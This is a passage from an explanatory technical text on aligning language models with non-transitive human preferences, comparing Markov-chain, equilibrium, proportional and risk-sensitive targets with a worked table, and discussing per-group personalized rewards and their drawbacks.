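The target policy is the chain's stationary distribution, the mix of responses that stays the same after another step. It always exists and is unique, and the chain approaches it at a geometric rate from any starting point. A developer only has to train one model that proposes improvements and then apply it repeatedly.

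When preferences are nearly transitive, this policy and the equilibrium are almost the same. They are identical in the symmetric cycle with a uniform reference policy, where both give each answer a third of the time. The next table compares several targets in the unequal population. The KL penalty is removed for every target except the Markov chain, where it is very weak. The reward model is a Bradley-Terry fit to equal numbers of comparisons for each pair. The last column shows how often the strongest single answer beats the policy.

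| Target | Brief | Medium | Long | Best win rate against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest Bradley-Terry reward | 0% | 100% | 0% | 65% |
| Equilibrium | 60% | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| Proportional rule | 45% | 35% | 20% | 54% |
| Stackelberg leader | 100% | 0% | 0% | 55% |
| Markov chain, uniform reference | 33% | 33% | 33% | 55% |

The Markov chain ignores the sizes of the majorities here because, with a very weak penalty, it always moves to the response that most often beats the current one. This can also make it miss a Condorcet winner. Suppose 55% of judges like a fourth answer best and the others like it least, while preferences among the other three form the two-thirds cycle. From any answer in the cycle, the chain usually moves to the next one, which two-thirds of judges prefer, rather than to the fourth, which only 55% prefer. With a uniform reference policy and τ = 0.1, the chain gives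 the fourth answer 24% of the probability, while the equilibrium gives it 35%. At τ = 0.01, the chain gives it less than 0.1% and the equilibrium gives it 98%. A developer who chooses the chain therefore can't rely on it to favor a Condorcet winner, and that reliability is one of the strongest reasons for choosing the equilibrium.

### Looking beyond the average

*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* keeps the game but changes how it scores a response, because an average win rate doesn't show how much results vary between opponents. A response that wins 90% of comparisons against half of its opponents and 20% against the other half averages 55%, which beats a response that wins 52% against every opponent. A risk-sensitive reward might instead average only the worst half of the matchups. The first response would then score 20% and the second 52%, so the second would rank higher.

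With any positive KL penalty, the risk-sensitive game has a unique equilibrium in which both players use the same policy, so self-play with one model still works. In the symmetric cycle with a uniform reference policy, every answer faces one even matchup, one favorable and one unfavorable, and the equilibrium again gives each answer a probability of one third. In general, though, the reward is no longer linear in the policy, and the policy can lose more than half of its ordinary comparisons. Estimating the worst matchups from a few sampled opponents also introduces bias. The paper reports better safety results without a statistically significant loss in win rate.

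Caution about opponents does not by itself protect a minority of judges, because P(y ≻ y') is already an average over all judges. The framework also lets a developer apply the risk measure to groups of judges, but the developer then needs to know how the groups' preferences differ.

### Separate rewards for separate groups

With that knowledge, a developer may not need the game. Each group in the two-thirds cycle has a consistent ranking, which an ordinary response-level reward can represent. Halpern and colleagues describe methods that group judges by demographics or choices and fit a reward to each group.

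If the model also has access to each user's group, it can give all users their favorite length of answer. It would then beat the equilibrium policy 5/6 of the time, like the earlier model that showed all three answers. The equilibrium's guarantee covers only policies that give every user the same distribution of answers. Without that information about groups, the model can show several answers, write a compromise, or pick one of the group policies at random. Picking in proportion to group size would reproduce the 45%, 35% and 20% of the unequal population.

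The main difficulty with personalization is that ordinary preference datasets often include little information about who gave each label. Halpern and colleagues describe a method that avoids sorting the judges by fitting a small set of rewards whose combined choices match the table, but several different sets may match it equally well. Personalization can also narrow the information people see and reinforce their existing views if the model always gives them what they already like.
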